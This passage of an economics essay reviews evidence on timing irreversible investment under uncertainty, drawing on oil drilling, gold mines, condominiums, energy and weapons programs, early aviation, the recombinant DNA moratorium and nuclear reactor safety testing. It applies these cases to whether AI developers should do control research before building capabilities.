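Companies have more experience than students and much more money at stake. Kellogg (2014), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, used data on oil drilling in Texas to test whether firms drill less when they expect the oil price to be more volatile. Drilling is a good test because a firm can't undo the spending once it has drilled a well, but the oil stays in the ground if it waits.

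Firms' expectations are difficult to measure. Kellogg used the prices of options on oil futures, which depend on how much traders think the oil price will move, to estimate over time the expected volatility of the price of oil 18 months ahead. He then fitted a model of a firm that chooses when to drill, and compared its best response to volatility with what firms did. Firms changed their drilling by about as much as was optimal in the model. The volatility estimates from option prices also explained firms' behavior better than measures based on past prices, which suggests that firms were looking ahead.

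This is the best evidence that companies can get the timing right. But each field in Kellogg's study had a single operator, so nobody else could drill first. The firms also had a reason to watch volatility, since ignoring changes in it would have cost them a significant amount.

Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, found that peers' decisions are as important as standard factors such as volatility in explaining when a firm invests. Following a neighbor can make sense if the neighbor's well provides information about the rock, but less so if the neighbor is also guessing.

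### Gold mines and the difficulty of stopping

Control-first development also depends on a developer's willingness to stop. In *When are real options exercised?* (1999 working paper, published 2002), Moel and Tufano studied the opening and closing of 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. They used a probit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how the probability that a mine was open in a given year depended on factors including the price of gold, its volatility, and the mine's costs and reserves.

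Whether a mine was open depended most, by far, on whether it had been open the year before. A typical mine had a 91.5 percent chance of being open if it had been open the previous year, and a 16 percent chance if it had been closed. As gold fell from about $470 an ounce to $330 between 1988 and 1993, the share of mines closed for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. The price then recovered, but few mines reopened.

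Real options theory predicts this inertia, because closing and reopening both cost money. It also predicts that uncertainty makes an open mine more likely to stay open, since the owner would regret paying to close it if the price then rose. Moel and Tufano found a small effect of this kind. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility raised the chance that an open mine stayed open from 91.5 to 94 percent. (There were only ten economic reopenings, too few to say much about restarting.)

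Uncertainty makes a firm slow to build and also slow to shut down what it has built. For an AI developer, the order of the work can therefore affect the decision even if the evidence is the same. Safety doubts that could delay building a system may not be enough to make the developer withdraw it once customers are paying for it.

A firm was also more likely to keep a mine open if its other mines were cheap to run, and firms with only one mine were quicker to close it. Shared equipment doesn't seem to explain this, because other mines in the same state or province had no more influence than distant ones. Moel and Tufano suspect the cause is how firms divide money internally, and a profitable company can afford to put off an unpleasant closure.

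### Apartment buildings and nearby competitors

Bulan, Mayer and Somerville (2009), in *Irreversible investment, real options, and competition*, tested the effects of uncertainty and competition outside the laboratory, using data on 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. They estimated how the monthly chance that a developer would start building depended on local prices and their volatility.

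Bulan and colleagues found that when volatility rose by one standard deviation, the monthly chance of building fell by 13 percent, about as much as if prices had fallen by 9 percent. They also cite a study of the Seattle area by Cunningham (2006), who found a similar drop of 11.3 percent. Under their fitted curve, a 13 percent lower chance of building lengthens the wait by only about 8 percent, or less than five months for a project that would otherwise have started after five years.

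Competition made developers less responsive to uncertainty. For each project, Bulan and colleagues counted the other projects that developers started within a kilometer over the next four years, which averaged 23. With 50 percent more competitors, the same rise in volatility reduced the chance of building by 9 percent instead of 13 percent. For the 5 percent of projects with the most competitors, the rise in volatility had almost no effect.

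This result also helps to rule out the explanation that developers avoid volatile markets because they dislike risk, rather than because they value the option to wait. If dislike of risk were the reason, it is hard to see why the number of competitors should matter. That number had no clear effect by itself on when developers built. It mattered only by changing how they responded to uncertainty, as one would expect if rivals reduce the value of waiting.

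Developers were also more likely to build when they expected prices to fall faster. Bulan and colleagues connect this to a model by Grenadier (1996), in which two owners of neighboring sites rush to build before the market gets worse, although both would prefer to wait. A falling market can therefore make competitors rush, just as a growing prize can.

The wider evidence is less consistent. Bulan and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that studies of property usually, but not always, find less building under uncertainty, and that results for manufacturing firms are mixed. In the chemical industry, volatile exchange rates discouraged new plants, while volatile demand and input prices had little effect. Long projects may partly explain the mixed results. Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996), whom they also cite, showed that uncertainty can speed up investment when a project takes time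 to complete and proceeds in stages. A firm that starts such a project early can still stop later, at least in principle.

### When experience teaches haste

Laboratory subjects who learned to wait did so over dozens of short rounds, in which a mistake cost them a few cents. Oil companies and property developers face similar decisions repeatedly, and their loss on each project is roughly limited to what they invest. A developer of a catastrophic technology may face the decision only once, so the relevant evidence is how people behave in their first rounds, when they tend to act too early.

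People can learn the wrong lesson even from repeated decisions if disasters are rare. In the opening example, waiting for conclusive research is better on average, but the technology is controllable four times out of five. In those cases, a developer who waited will find that it gave up 15 without any benefit, 10 through the delay and 5 on the research.

Suppose a developer faces five such decisions in a row and, like the laboratory subjects, adjusts after each one toward whatever would have paid more. The chance that all five technologies are controllable is 33 percent. In that case, the developer would learn from every result to wait less, and would reach the sixth decision more confident and less patient. If one of the five were uncontrollable, the developer would learn the correct lesson, but perhaps after an irreparable loss.

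Oil companies also have the advantage of being able to use market data to measure how uncertain the price is. An AI developer has no comparable measure of the risk of a catastrophe. It must rely on its own researchers and outside experts, who disagree widely, so a developer that wants to build can choose the estimate it likes.

A developer could practice on smaller decisions, such as limited releases that it can withdraw. This would probably help with ordinary faults, which show up quickly and do limited damage. But the students in the companion experiment lost most of their patience as soon as they had rivals, so habits learned without competition may not last. It would be safer for the developer to calculate which research results would make it stop, and to commit to that rule, before it has a system to shut down.

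## Energy and weapons programs: sequences that were calculated or measured

Governments have sometimes worked out in advance when a program should go ahead and when it should stop. American economists did this in the 1970s and early 1980s for the breeder reactor and for synthetic fuel from coal. Such calculations are rare for weapons programs, but there are enough programs to compare those that tested before production with those that didn't.

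### The breeder reactor

A breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it uses. In the 1970s, its value to the United States depended on how much cheap uranium was left and how fast demand for electricity would grow. If uranium became scarce while demand kept rising, breeders could save a lot of money. Otherwise, ordinary reactors would be cheaper.

Economic models had not produced agreement on what to do about the U.S. breeder reactor program. The Joint Economic Committee's *Fast breeder reactor decision*, a 1976 study for Congress, reported that nearly all the major analyses had compared only a future with the breeder and a future without it. Manne and Richels (1978), in *A decision analysis of the U.S. breeder reactor program*, recast the problem as a decision tree, which sets out choices and chance events in the order they occur, and compared research strategies ranging from speeding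 up the program to abandoning it.

A small decision tree with invented numbers shows why the intermediate strategies matter. Suppose a demonstration reactor costs 2 and commercial deployment costs another 8. Breeders are worth 40 if uranium is scarce and demand is high, and nothing otherwise. A government that skips the demonstration can still start from scratch once it learns that it needs breeders, but they will arrive late and be worth only 20. If the probability of scarce uranium is 0.4 and the probability of high demand is 0.5, the chance of needing breeders is 20 percent. If the probability of high demand falls to 0.2, the chance is 8 percent.

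| Strategy | Value at a 20% chance of need | Value at an 8% chance of need |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to the whole program now | −2 | −6.8 |
| Build the demonstration, then decide | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Wait, and start only if needed | 2 | 0.8 |
| Abandon the breeder | 0 | 0 |

In this tree, the government pays for the demonstration reactor so that it can deploy breeders on time, an option worth 6.4 at the higher chance of need. The reactor provides no information about uranium or demand. If the chance of need is below about 9 percent, the option is worth less than it costs, so waiting is better.

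The real forecasts moved in that direction as electricity demand grew much more slowly than planners had expected and uranium proved plentiful. The planned demonstration plant was the Clinch River Breeder Reactor in Tennessee. President Carter tried to cancel it in 1977, mainly because he feared the spread of plutonium, but Congress kept funding it until October 1983. By then the project had cost about $1.7 billion, and the reactor had not been built.

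A delay also affects what people build in the meantime. In *Waiting for the Breeder*, Manne studied which fossil, nuclear and peaking plants (plants that run only when demand is highest) utilities should install while nobody knows when the breeder reactor will be available. The cost of waiting for a technology therefore depends partly on how good the substitutes are.

The Joint Economic Committee's study raised the more basic objection that the breeder might benefit people alive at the time but bring major losses to later generations, and that cost-benefit analysis can't settle such a choice. The small tree above has the same limitation, because all its outcomes are amounts of money that one government gains or loses.

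### Synthetic fuel from coal

The United States could learn whether it needed breeder reactors simply by waiting, but it could learn what liquid fuel from coal would cost only by building plants. Estimates around 1980 ranged from $24 to $80 a barrel.

Weitzman, Newey and Rabin (1981) argued in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* that the government should ask only whether coal liquids looked promising enough to pay for the next step, and ask again after each one. They used the Roberts and Weitzman rule for staged investment to answer this question, which they thought should replace the political debate over a crash program to produce one or two million barrels a day by 1990.

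They assumed that $10 billion in subsidies would pay for three to five full-sized plants, each using a different process. The plants would remove $10 of the standard deviation in the cost per barrel. If the results were good, an industry producing a million barrels a day would follow after ten years. At their real interest rate of 5 percent, each dollar by which coal liquids were cheaper than oil would then be worth about $3.9 billion in present value. Their inputs imply a different cutoff for each degree of freedom to stop:

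| What the government can do | Start if a barrel of coal liquids is expected to cost at most |
|---|---|
| Commit now to the subsidies and the industry | $2.54 less than oil |
| Pay all the subsidies, then decide on the industry | about $3.35 more than oil |
| Stop at any point | $11 more than oil |

The option to stop at any point is worth a great deal here. If the government went ahead regardless at the $11 cutoff, it could expect the industry to lose about $43 billion in present value, on top of the subsidies.

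The best estimate in 1980 was that coal liquids would cost $44 a barrel, including $10 for likely cost overruns. Oil cost $30. The $14 gap exceeded even the most generous cutoff, so the program was worth starting only if the gap would narrow. For that, real oil prices had to grow by more than 1.5 percent a year if coal was the only cost that rose with them, or by more than 3.2 percent if half of the total cost did. Weitzman and colleagues thought such growth plausible enough to recommend starting. But they pointed out that estimates of synthetic fuel costs had stayed just above the price of oil for more than 25 years, and had jumped when oil prices did.

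Their recommendation depended on the government dropping the program after a bad result, or if its expectations merely failed to improve for some time.

They found only one argument for a subsidy truly convincing. A company that builds the first plant pays for information that its competitors can also use, so it may not build even when the information is worth more to everyone combined than it costs. Control research has the same problem when other developers can use the results for free.

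Congress had meanwhile created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, with targets of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and two million by 1992. Oil prices fell instead of rising. The corporation supported only a handful of projects, and Congress voted to abolish it in 1985.

Weitzman and colleagues treated the future price of oil as known, and building the plants could resolve only the uncertainty about cost. But the oil price determined whether the plants were worth building, and the government could have learned it by waiting. An analysis that includes only the uncertainty that building can resolve therefore leads to starting too many projects too soon.

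The economists Linda Cohen and Roger Noll studied both energy programs in *The Technology Pork Barrel* (1991). They argued that politicians tend to keep large demonstration projects going after they are no longer economically justified, because the contracts and jobs have supporters in Congress. If that is right, a government that expects it won't be able to stop midway should use a cutoff of about $3.35 instead of $11, or the negative cutoff if it can't stop at all.

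### Measuring concurrency

Military planners have argued for decades about concurrency, which means starting production of a system before its development and testing are finished. Glass (1988), in *Concurrent Weapons Development and Production*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, measured it by how much of a weapon's initial operational testing was still to come when production began. In these tests, soldiers use the weapon in the field under realistic conditions. If the tests run from t₁ to t₂ and the Pentagon approves production at time m, concurrency is

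(t₂ − m)/(t₂ − t₁) × 100.

So if the tests take 20 months and approval comes after five, concurrency is 75 percent.

Glass had complete data for 14 major systems that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the armed forces. Cost is the latest estimate per unit as a percentage of the original estimate, adjusted for changes in quantity and economic forecasts. Delay is how late the first unit was ready for operations, as a percentage of the time planned to reach that point.

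| Concurrency | Programs | Average concurrency | Unit cost, % of plan | Delay, % of planned time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 79% | 288 | 50 |
| Medium | 5 | 45% | 233 | 71 |
| Low | 5 | 15% | 193 | 59 |

Costs rose more in the more concurrent programs, but the relationship is weak. The correlation is 0.38, so concurrency accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in cost growth. With only 14 programs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. The averages also depend heavily on one artillery shell, the Copperhead, whose unit cost reached 527 percent of the plan. Without it, the average for the high group falls from 288 to 208 percent, below that of the medium group.

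Glass reports a correlation of 0.12 between concurrency and delays, which is close to zero. The published figures for the 14 programs give −0.12 instead, so the more concurrent programs had slightly shorter delays. An earlier review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the secretary of defense, covered 62 programs from 1940 to 1977 and also found no correlation between concurrency and meeting cost, schedule or performance goals. But the board did not publish its detailed data or definitions, so Glass could not check the result.

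These null results probably make concurrency look safer than it is, because Glass's sample contains only weapons that the armed forces eventually received. It leaves out canceled programs such as the Army's DIVAD anti-aircraft gun, which went into production well before testing was complete. The Pentagon canceled DIVAD in 1985, after buying 146 guns, because tests had raised doubts about how well it worked.

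But concurrency could still save time despite these delays. The delay figures compare each program with its own plan, and concurrent programs are planned to be quick. A weapon planned for four years that takes six is 50 percent behind schedule, but it still arrives before one that was planned for eight years and takes eight. Finding out whether concurrency saves time would require knowing how long the same program would have taken without it. Glass suggested that Congress require the Pentagon to prepare a non-concurrent alternative plan for its most concurrent high-priority programs.

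Without that comparison, policy alternated between overlapping testing with production and testing first. Contracts in the 1960s encouraged overlap, and the C-5 cargo plane developed cracks in its wings in 1969, six months after the Air Force had agreed to buy a second batch. Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard then introduced "fly before buy", which required prototypes to pass tests before production. In 1977 the Defense Science Board decided that programs were taking too long and recommended more overlap. In the 1980s a presidential commission led by Packard again recommended testing first.

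### Knowing enough before the next commitment

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has tested a broader version of the same idea. It checks whether programs had certain knowledge before each major commitment. In 2018 GAO compared eight practices for gaining this knowledge across 15 programs already in production, and GAO (2019) extended the analysis to 17 programs. Three of the practices were associated with significantly lower growth in both cost and schedule. These include showing that all critical technologies work in nearly final form before development starts, and completing a preliminary design review early.

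Nextgov's *More reality checks could help keep DOD programs on time* (2022) reports that an early design review was associated with 36 percent less cost growth and 31 percent less schedule growth. The effect is larger and clearer than the one Glass found for concurrency, but GAO called its analysis exploratory. GAO tested eight practices against two outcomes, which makes 16 comparisons, and at the usual 5 percent significance level, chance alone would produce almost one positive result. More findings met that standard than chance would suggest, though the sample was very small.

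GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines a newer fast track for programs that are supposed to deliver within five years. Of the 40 programs that joined it between 2018 and 2025, 18 started with immature technologies. Nine of the programs that began with several such technologies have made limited progress maturing them. GAO recommended that fast-track programs either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

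In the same assessment, GAO reports that major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, and it partly blames slow, linear development. This is a reason for caution about a strict sequence. GAO recommends that programs repeat cycles of design, testing and production, starting with a small set of capabilities that users can try. This approach is closer to the pilot in the speed-limit model than to finishing all research before building anything.

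### Urgent programs and difficult programs

Concurrent programs may cost more for reasons other than concurrency, such as urgency or difficulty, because programs aren't assigned to it at random. In wartime, commanders accept waste to get weapons sooner. Glass's examples include depth charges that the US Navy developed and produced within four months during the First World War to fight German submarines. Programs that urgent would probably cost more than planned even if production waited for development to finish. RAND's *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth* compared six programs whose costs had grown enormously with four whose costs had grown little, and found that the six tended to be much larger and more complex. If the Pentagon also uses concurrency more often for its largest and most complex programs, some of the cost growth associated with concurrency will come from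 size and complexity.

The bias can also make the statistics understate the harm. Managers may start production early because they already trust the technology, in which case concurrent programs would be easier than average. Others have cited the Polaris submarine program, the Minuteman missile and the F-5E fighter as concurrent programs that succeeded. The Pentagon approved production of the Pershing I missile more than two years before field testing began, and the missile met its most important goals without significant cost increases or delays.

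Some motives for concurrency have little to do with urgency or difficulty. Glass notes that contractors may favor it because the government commits production money sooner, and that managers may want to see delivery before they change jobs. He also observes that the Pentagon cancels few programs once it has approved even low-rate production. Early production therefore uses up the option to stop, and some of the people who recommend it benefit from that.

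### The F-35

The F-35 fighter is the Pentagon's most expensive weapon system and one of its most concurrent, meaning that production overlapped with development. Production began in 2006, and the last phase of the original development program ended in March 2024, more than a decade late, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). The overlap lasted almost 18 years. The program has delivered more than 1,100 aircraft.

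The estimated cost of developing and buying the planes, including inflation, was $233 billion in 2001, $396 billion in 2012 and $485 billion in December 2023. GAO identified inadequate knowledge and high levels of concurrency as the major drivers of the program's cost growth and delays, but did not say how much each contributed.

The direct cost of repairs seems to be a small part of the program's cost growth. One Pentagon estimate put the cost of changes due to concurrency at $1.41 billion, mostly for retrofitting aircraft already in use. That is less than 1 percent of the $252 billion increase in the cost estimate since 2001. If concurrency did much of the damage to the program, it must have done so in other ways, such as by disrupting production and yielding planes that couldn't do their job.

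*$21 Billion Worth of F-35 Concurrency Orphans*, by POGO, a group that campaigns against government waste, counts the second kind of cost. The Pentagon spent $39.4 billion on F-35s bought between 2007 and 2014. These early planes needed new software and modifications such as structural reinforcement to become fully capable of combat. The $39.4 billion shows how much the Pentagon had spent before it had the finished design, not how much it wasted, since pilots could still train in these planes.

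Some problems cost far more to leave in place than to retrofit. The F-35 program identified shortfalls in the plane's power and cooling in 2008, two years after production had started. Newer equipment needs even more of both, so the engine has to work harder than its makers intended and wears out sooner. Program officials estimate that the extra wear has added $38 billion to the plane's lifetime cost.

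The F-35 program then repeated the pattern with an upgrade. Technology Refresh 3 is a $1.9 billion package of computer hardware and software that the plane needs for many of the new capabilities planned in a larger upgrade called Block 4. Lockheed Martin built planes for the package before the software worked. Defense One (2025) reported that the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for a year, until July 2024, and has since accepted them with a reduced version of the software. During the halt, new planes went straight from the factory into storage. Air & Space Forces Magazine attributed the delay to concurrency, the attempt to develop, test and operate the plane at the same time.

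All 110 aircraft that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. Block 4 is more than $6 billion over its original estimate. The Pentagon now expects to finish a smaller version in 2031, about five years after the full upgrade was originally due.

More recent production figures are not public. The Pentagon has blocked publication of GAO's 2026 production review, the first time in more than two decades that it has withheld an entire edition, according to Allison's *Britain has not seen suppressed American F-35 report* (2026). GAO's separate review of maintenance and readiness, *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), was published. It found that the share of time the planes could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67 percent in fiscal 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal 2025. The share of time they could perform all of them fell from 38 to 25 percent.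 Air Force officials blamed part of the latest drop on new jets with delayed software, but also on scarce parts and corrosion, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

The law already limited concurrency when the F-35 program started. Since the 1987 Defense Authorization Act, a major program may not go beyond "low-rate" production until it has completed initial operational testing. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2023) reported that by 2023 the program was building more than 125 planes a year, although simulator delays had kept the Pentagon from completing the tests required for full-rate production. A rule that allows limited building before testing therefore needs to state the limit as a number. For an AI developer, the equivalent of low-rate production would be internal use or a small release, and either can also grow a great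 deal before the tests are finished.

### Losses that money can repair

The F-35 program could store unfinished planes and retrofit flawed ones, and the Army could stop buying DIVAD guns. Most of the losses in these programs were money and time. The record therefore supports two parts of the theory fairly well, that stopping points add value and that early production makes stopping harder. It provides no estimate of how often building first would cause an irreparable loss.

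The best order can depend on that missing number. Suppose that starting production early is worth 10, with an even chance that testing will then reveal a flaw that costs 8 to fix in the units already built. Starting early gains 6 on average, even though half of such programs would need expensive retrofits. Now suppose that the technology could also cause an irreversible loss of 200 before the tests are finished, and that testing first would prevent it. Starting early is then worthwhile only if the chance of that loss is below 3 percent.

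## Case histories: aircraft, recombinant DNA and nuclear reactors

Statistics on weapons programs give averages over many projects. The history of a single technology can show what its developers knew when they decided what to work on first. The first airplanes, the gene-splicing research of the 1970s and American nuclear power are worth comparing because the developers took the steps in a different order each time. The same five questions apply to each:

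1. What was irreversible?
2. Could anyone study control before the capability existed?
3. What did delay cost?
4. Was there a rival?
5. Does the outcome fit the theory?

According to the theory, control research should come first when the possible loss is permanent, delay does little harm, the research can succeed without the finished technology, and no rival is close.

### The Wright brothers and Samuel Langley

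On December 8, 1903, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched a piloted airplane over the Potomac River, and it fell into the water within seconds. Nine days later Wilbur and Orville Wright, two bicycle makers from Ohio, made the first controlled, powered flight, as The Henry Ford museum recounts.

The Wright brothers worked on control first. Wilbur wrote to the Smithsonian for books on flight in May 1899, according to the FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness*, and that year the brothers built a kite with a five-foot wingspan to test a way of rolling an aircraft by twisting its wings. Their 1900 glider produced too little lift, so they flew it mostly as a kite. The 1901 glider carried a pilot for up to 400 feet but still had less lift than Wilbur had calculated. The brothers then tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel. In 1902 they made more than 700 flights in a third glider,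 the first aircraft that a pilot could steer in pitch, roll and yaw. They added an engine only after these flights.

Langley worked on power first. In 1896 he flew an unmanned steam-driven model for more than half a mile, and two years later the War Department gave him $50,000 to build a full-sized machine. His team built an excellent 52-horsepower engine, but the steering was so primitive that the pilot would have had almost no control, according to Invention & Technology's *The Feud Between The Wright Brothers & The Smithsonian*.

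| | Wright brothers | Langley |
|---|---|---|
| First problem studied | Control | Power |
| Total spending | Under $1,000 | About $70,000 |
| Engine | About 12 horsepower | 52 horsepower |
| Piloted flights before adding power | More than 700 in 1902 | None |
| Result in December 1903 | Controlled flight | Second crash in two attempts |

The spending figures come from David McCullough's biography of the Wrights, which Grinder and Cooper (2017), in *Winning Without Subsidies*, cite.

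The irreversible loss that the experimenters risked was a pilot's death. Gliders carried this risk too, and the German pioneer Otto Lilienthal had died after a glider crash in 1896. But the Wrights could start with a kite and then make short, low flights. Langley's pilot, Charles Manly, first tested the controls in a full-sized machine catapulted from the roof of a houseboat. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that he barely survived the second crash.

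Control was unusually easy to study in advance because a glider responds to its controls much as a powered airplane does, with gravity taking the place of the engine. The sequencing rule, which puts first the task with the higher probability of failure per unit of cost, therefore strongly favored starting with gliders. If a glider program had cost Langley $1,000 and the powered machine $70,000, he should have started with power only if it was more than 70 times as likely to fail as control. The $1,000 probably overstates the cost of a glider program, because it is what the Wrights spent on their gliders, engine and airplane together. The brothers also discovered the mistake about lift while testing gliders, before they had paid for an engine.

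Delay did the Wrights little harm. They paid for the work from their bicycle profits, so no investor or customer was pressing them. Meanwhile, other people were improving gasoline engines for cars, which probably made the last step, adding an engine, easier.

Langley was in more of a hurry. After a successful test of a quarter-scale model in August 1903, he went directly to the full-sized craft, with modifications he could not test, according to Pilotfriend's *Samuel P. Langley and the Aerodrome*. He knew that others were trying to fly first, and the War Department was also pressing him. The theory of preemption predicts this behavior from a developer with rivals. Langley might have beaten the Wrights by nine days if his machine had held together.

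The outcome fits the theory, but less closely than the usual account suggests. Mississippi State University's *The Dark, Unhappy Ending* explains that Langley's machine broke under the strain of the catapult. Nobody therefore found out whether Manly could have controlled it in the air, so the crash is better evidence against skipping tests than against developing power before control.

Control was also part of the capability, because an airplane that nobody can steer is useless to its owner. The Wrights collected the whole return on their control research, including a 1906 patent on their steering method. Their success is therefore weak evidence that developers would pay for control research that mainly protects people who aren't their customers.

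### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists have joined from different organisms. In the early 1970s Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined the DNA of two viruses. One was SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents. Berg next planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human intestine. Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab* reports that the plan shocked some of his colleagues.

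In 1973, the chairs of a scientific conference that had discussed the new methods wrote to warn the National Academy of Sciences that hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. The academy asked Berg to lead a study group. Its members included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had developed the basic technique of gene splicing, according to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*.

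The group published a letter in *Science* on July 26, 1974, asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Many protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and decided, over some objections, that the work should resume under strict rules. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines that prohibited some experiments and required containment for others. Containment could be physical, such as sealed rooms, or biological, such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

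*The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that NIH relaxed the guidelines as scientists learned more about the altered organisms. Twenty years after Asilomar, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some were part of the curriculum in good high schools. Scientists had done millions of experiments, with no documented harm to public health.

The feared loss was irreversible, since nobody can recall a harmful microbe once it is reproducing in the wild. But scientists could study control only partly in advance. They could design sealed rooms and weakened bacteria without making anything dangerous, but they had to make bacteria with foreign genes to learn whether such bacteria were dangerous. Berg and Singer admit that the participants at Asilomar had little data on which to base a judgment.

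The seven-month moratorium therefore produced little of the information that gives waiting its quasi-option value. It gave scientists time to agree on containment, but most of the evidence came later, from contained experiments. The 1976 guidelines worked much like the adaptive speed limit in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, because they set a low cap, which NIH raised as knowledge grew.

The moratorium lasted seven months, and the formal guidelines came almost two years after the original letter. Scientists had to wait longer to do the experiments that the guidelines prohibited. A delay at the start of a field may also push back everything that follows, including medicines. Berg and Singer say that useful products took longer than scientists had expected, but they attribute this to the difficulty of the experiments.

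#### Was the pause needless?

Some scientists argued at the time that the experiments posed no risk, and Berg and Singer write that by 1995 the overwhelming assessment was that these scientists were right. On this view, the moratorium delayed valuable research and achieved nothing.

A pause can be a good decision even if the danger turns out not to exist. Suppose, as in the opening example, that the possible loss is twice as large as the benefit. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a seven-month delay reduces the benefit by about 2.8 percent. The pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the loss by more than 1.4 percentage points. For a two-year delay, the figure is about 4.7 points. It is debatable whether the scientists should have put the danger that high in 1974, but they knew very little about it, and a seven-month delay reduced the benefit only slightly.

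Scientists did the early recombinant DNA experiments under strict containment rules, and NIH prohibited the experiments that looked most dangerous. The safe record therefore cannot show that these experiments would have been harmless without precautions. It is much better evidence about the ordinary experiments that scientists later did in huge numbers under relaxed rules.

#### Did the pause make the research acceptable?

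Berg and Singer defend the moratorium mainly for its political effect. They argue that open discussion built a consensus for a measured approach, which let scientists avoid restrictive national legislation. A seven-month pause would save time on average if it lowered the chance of a law stopping the research for five years by more than about 12 percentage points.

They are not neutral judges, since both helped to organize the Asilomar meeting. The moratorium could also have made restrictive laws more likely. Some scientists feared that the public debate would lead to crippling restrictions, and a warning from the inventors of a technique is likely to frighten people who had never heard of it. Congress passed no such law, but nobody knows what it would have done without the moratorium.

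The form of the rules also mattered, because NIH could revise its guidelines much more easily than Congress could repeal a law. Starting with strict rules therefore carried less risk of being stuck with them. But some special treatment continued after the fear had faded. In 1995 Berg and Singer complained that plants with precise genetic changes still faced stricter requirements than plants from traditional breeding, whose genetic changes are mostly unknown.

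#### Why rivals complied

Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, although scientists compete to publish first and commercial interest in gene splicing was growing. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was in effect.

The scientists best placed to do the experiments, including Berg, Boyer and Cohen, had signed the letter, so others had less reason to fear that the leaders would pull ahead. Scientists also gain little from secret experiments, because credit comes from publishing. Legal risk may have helped keep the later rules in force. Time's *Doomsday* reports that lawyers at Asilomar lectured the participants on their legal responsibilities if an accident occurred.

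The case fits the theory fairly well, since the delay was short, the possible loss was permanent and rivals could be reasonably confident that others were waiting too. AI companies have less reason for that confidence, because a company can profit from a secret advance by using it internally.

### Reactors before the cooling test

The American nuclear industry worked in the opposite order. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown because radioactive material in it continues to decay. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency core cooling system has to flood the fuel before it melts. Utilities ordered dozens of large reactors before anyone had tested an emergency core cooling system in one.

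The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has regulated the industry since 1975, recounts in a short history of its work that competition between two manufacturers set off the rush to order reactors. In 1963 General Electric offered to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money but hoped to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. Utilities ordered about 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967.

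New reactor designs also grew to 800 and then 1,000 megawatts, while the industry had experience operating only plants of about 200 megawatts or less. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued construction permits for 38 plants larger than Oyster Creek before Oyster Creek started up in 1969.

Engineers had relied on the containment building, the strong outer shell, to hold in radioactivity even if the fuel melted. But as reactors grew, their cores produced more heat, and manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a meltdown could breach containment if emergency cooling failed. Public safety now depended mainly on emergency cooling, which, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, no experiment had tested in a large reactor.

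#### A test that came ten years late

An AEC contractor in Idaho had anticipated the problem. In 1963 it began the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a program to build a small reactor, deliberately break a cooling pipe and observe the results. The planned cost was $19.4 million, less than a third of the price of Oyster Creek. Workers broke ground in October 1964, and the laboratory expected to run the test in the winter of 1968, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect*.

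In 1965 the engineers had to redesign the LOFT reactor because commercial plants were switching to a different metal for their fuel rods. When the project was about 10 percent complete, Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the AEC, stopped work to impose stricter quality standards. He also thought that good engineering would prevent the accidents LOFT was meant to study, and that studying their course in detail was therefore a waste of money. The AEC's safety regulators disagreed but had no research budget of their own, according to the Idaho National Laboratory history. The AEC diverted money from LOFT to the breeder reactor, and the first test with nuclear fuel was not until December 1978.

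The Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* lists reactors and orders by year, which makes it possible to compare the research with the industry's growth:

| Year | Safety research | Reactors operable at year's end | Total ordered by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Construction of LOFT begins | 13 | 22 |
| 1968 | Planned date of the test | 13 | 94 |
| 1971 | Small-scale cooling tests fail | 22 | 138 |
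| 1973 | Hearings end and the AEC adopts final rules | 42 | 218 |
| 1978 | First LOFT test with nuclear fuel | 70 | 259 |
| 1985 | LOFT ends with a deliberate fuel melt | 96 | 259 |

Even on schedule, the test would have come after utilities had ordered most of the reactors that were running in 1978. By the time it took place, they had placed every order in the table, which runs to 2003.

The first warning came from preliminary experiments for LOFT in late 1970 and early 1971. Researchers used an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They let the cooling water escape and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked it, and about 90 percent flowed out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result didn't prove that emergency cooling would fail. But nobody had predicted it,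 which cast doubt on engineers' methods for predicting how real plants would behave.

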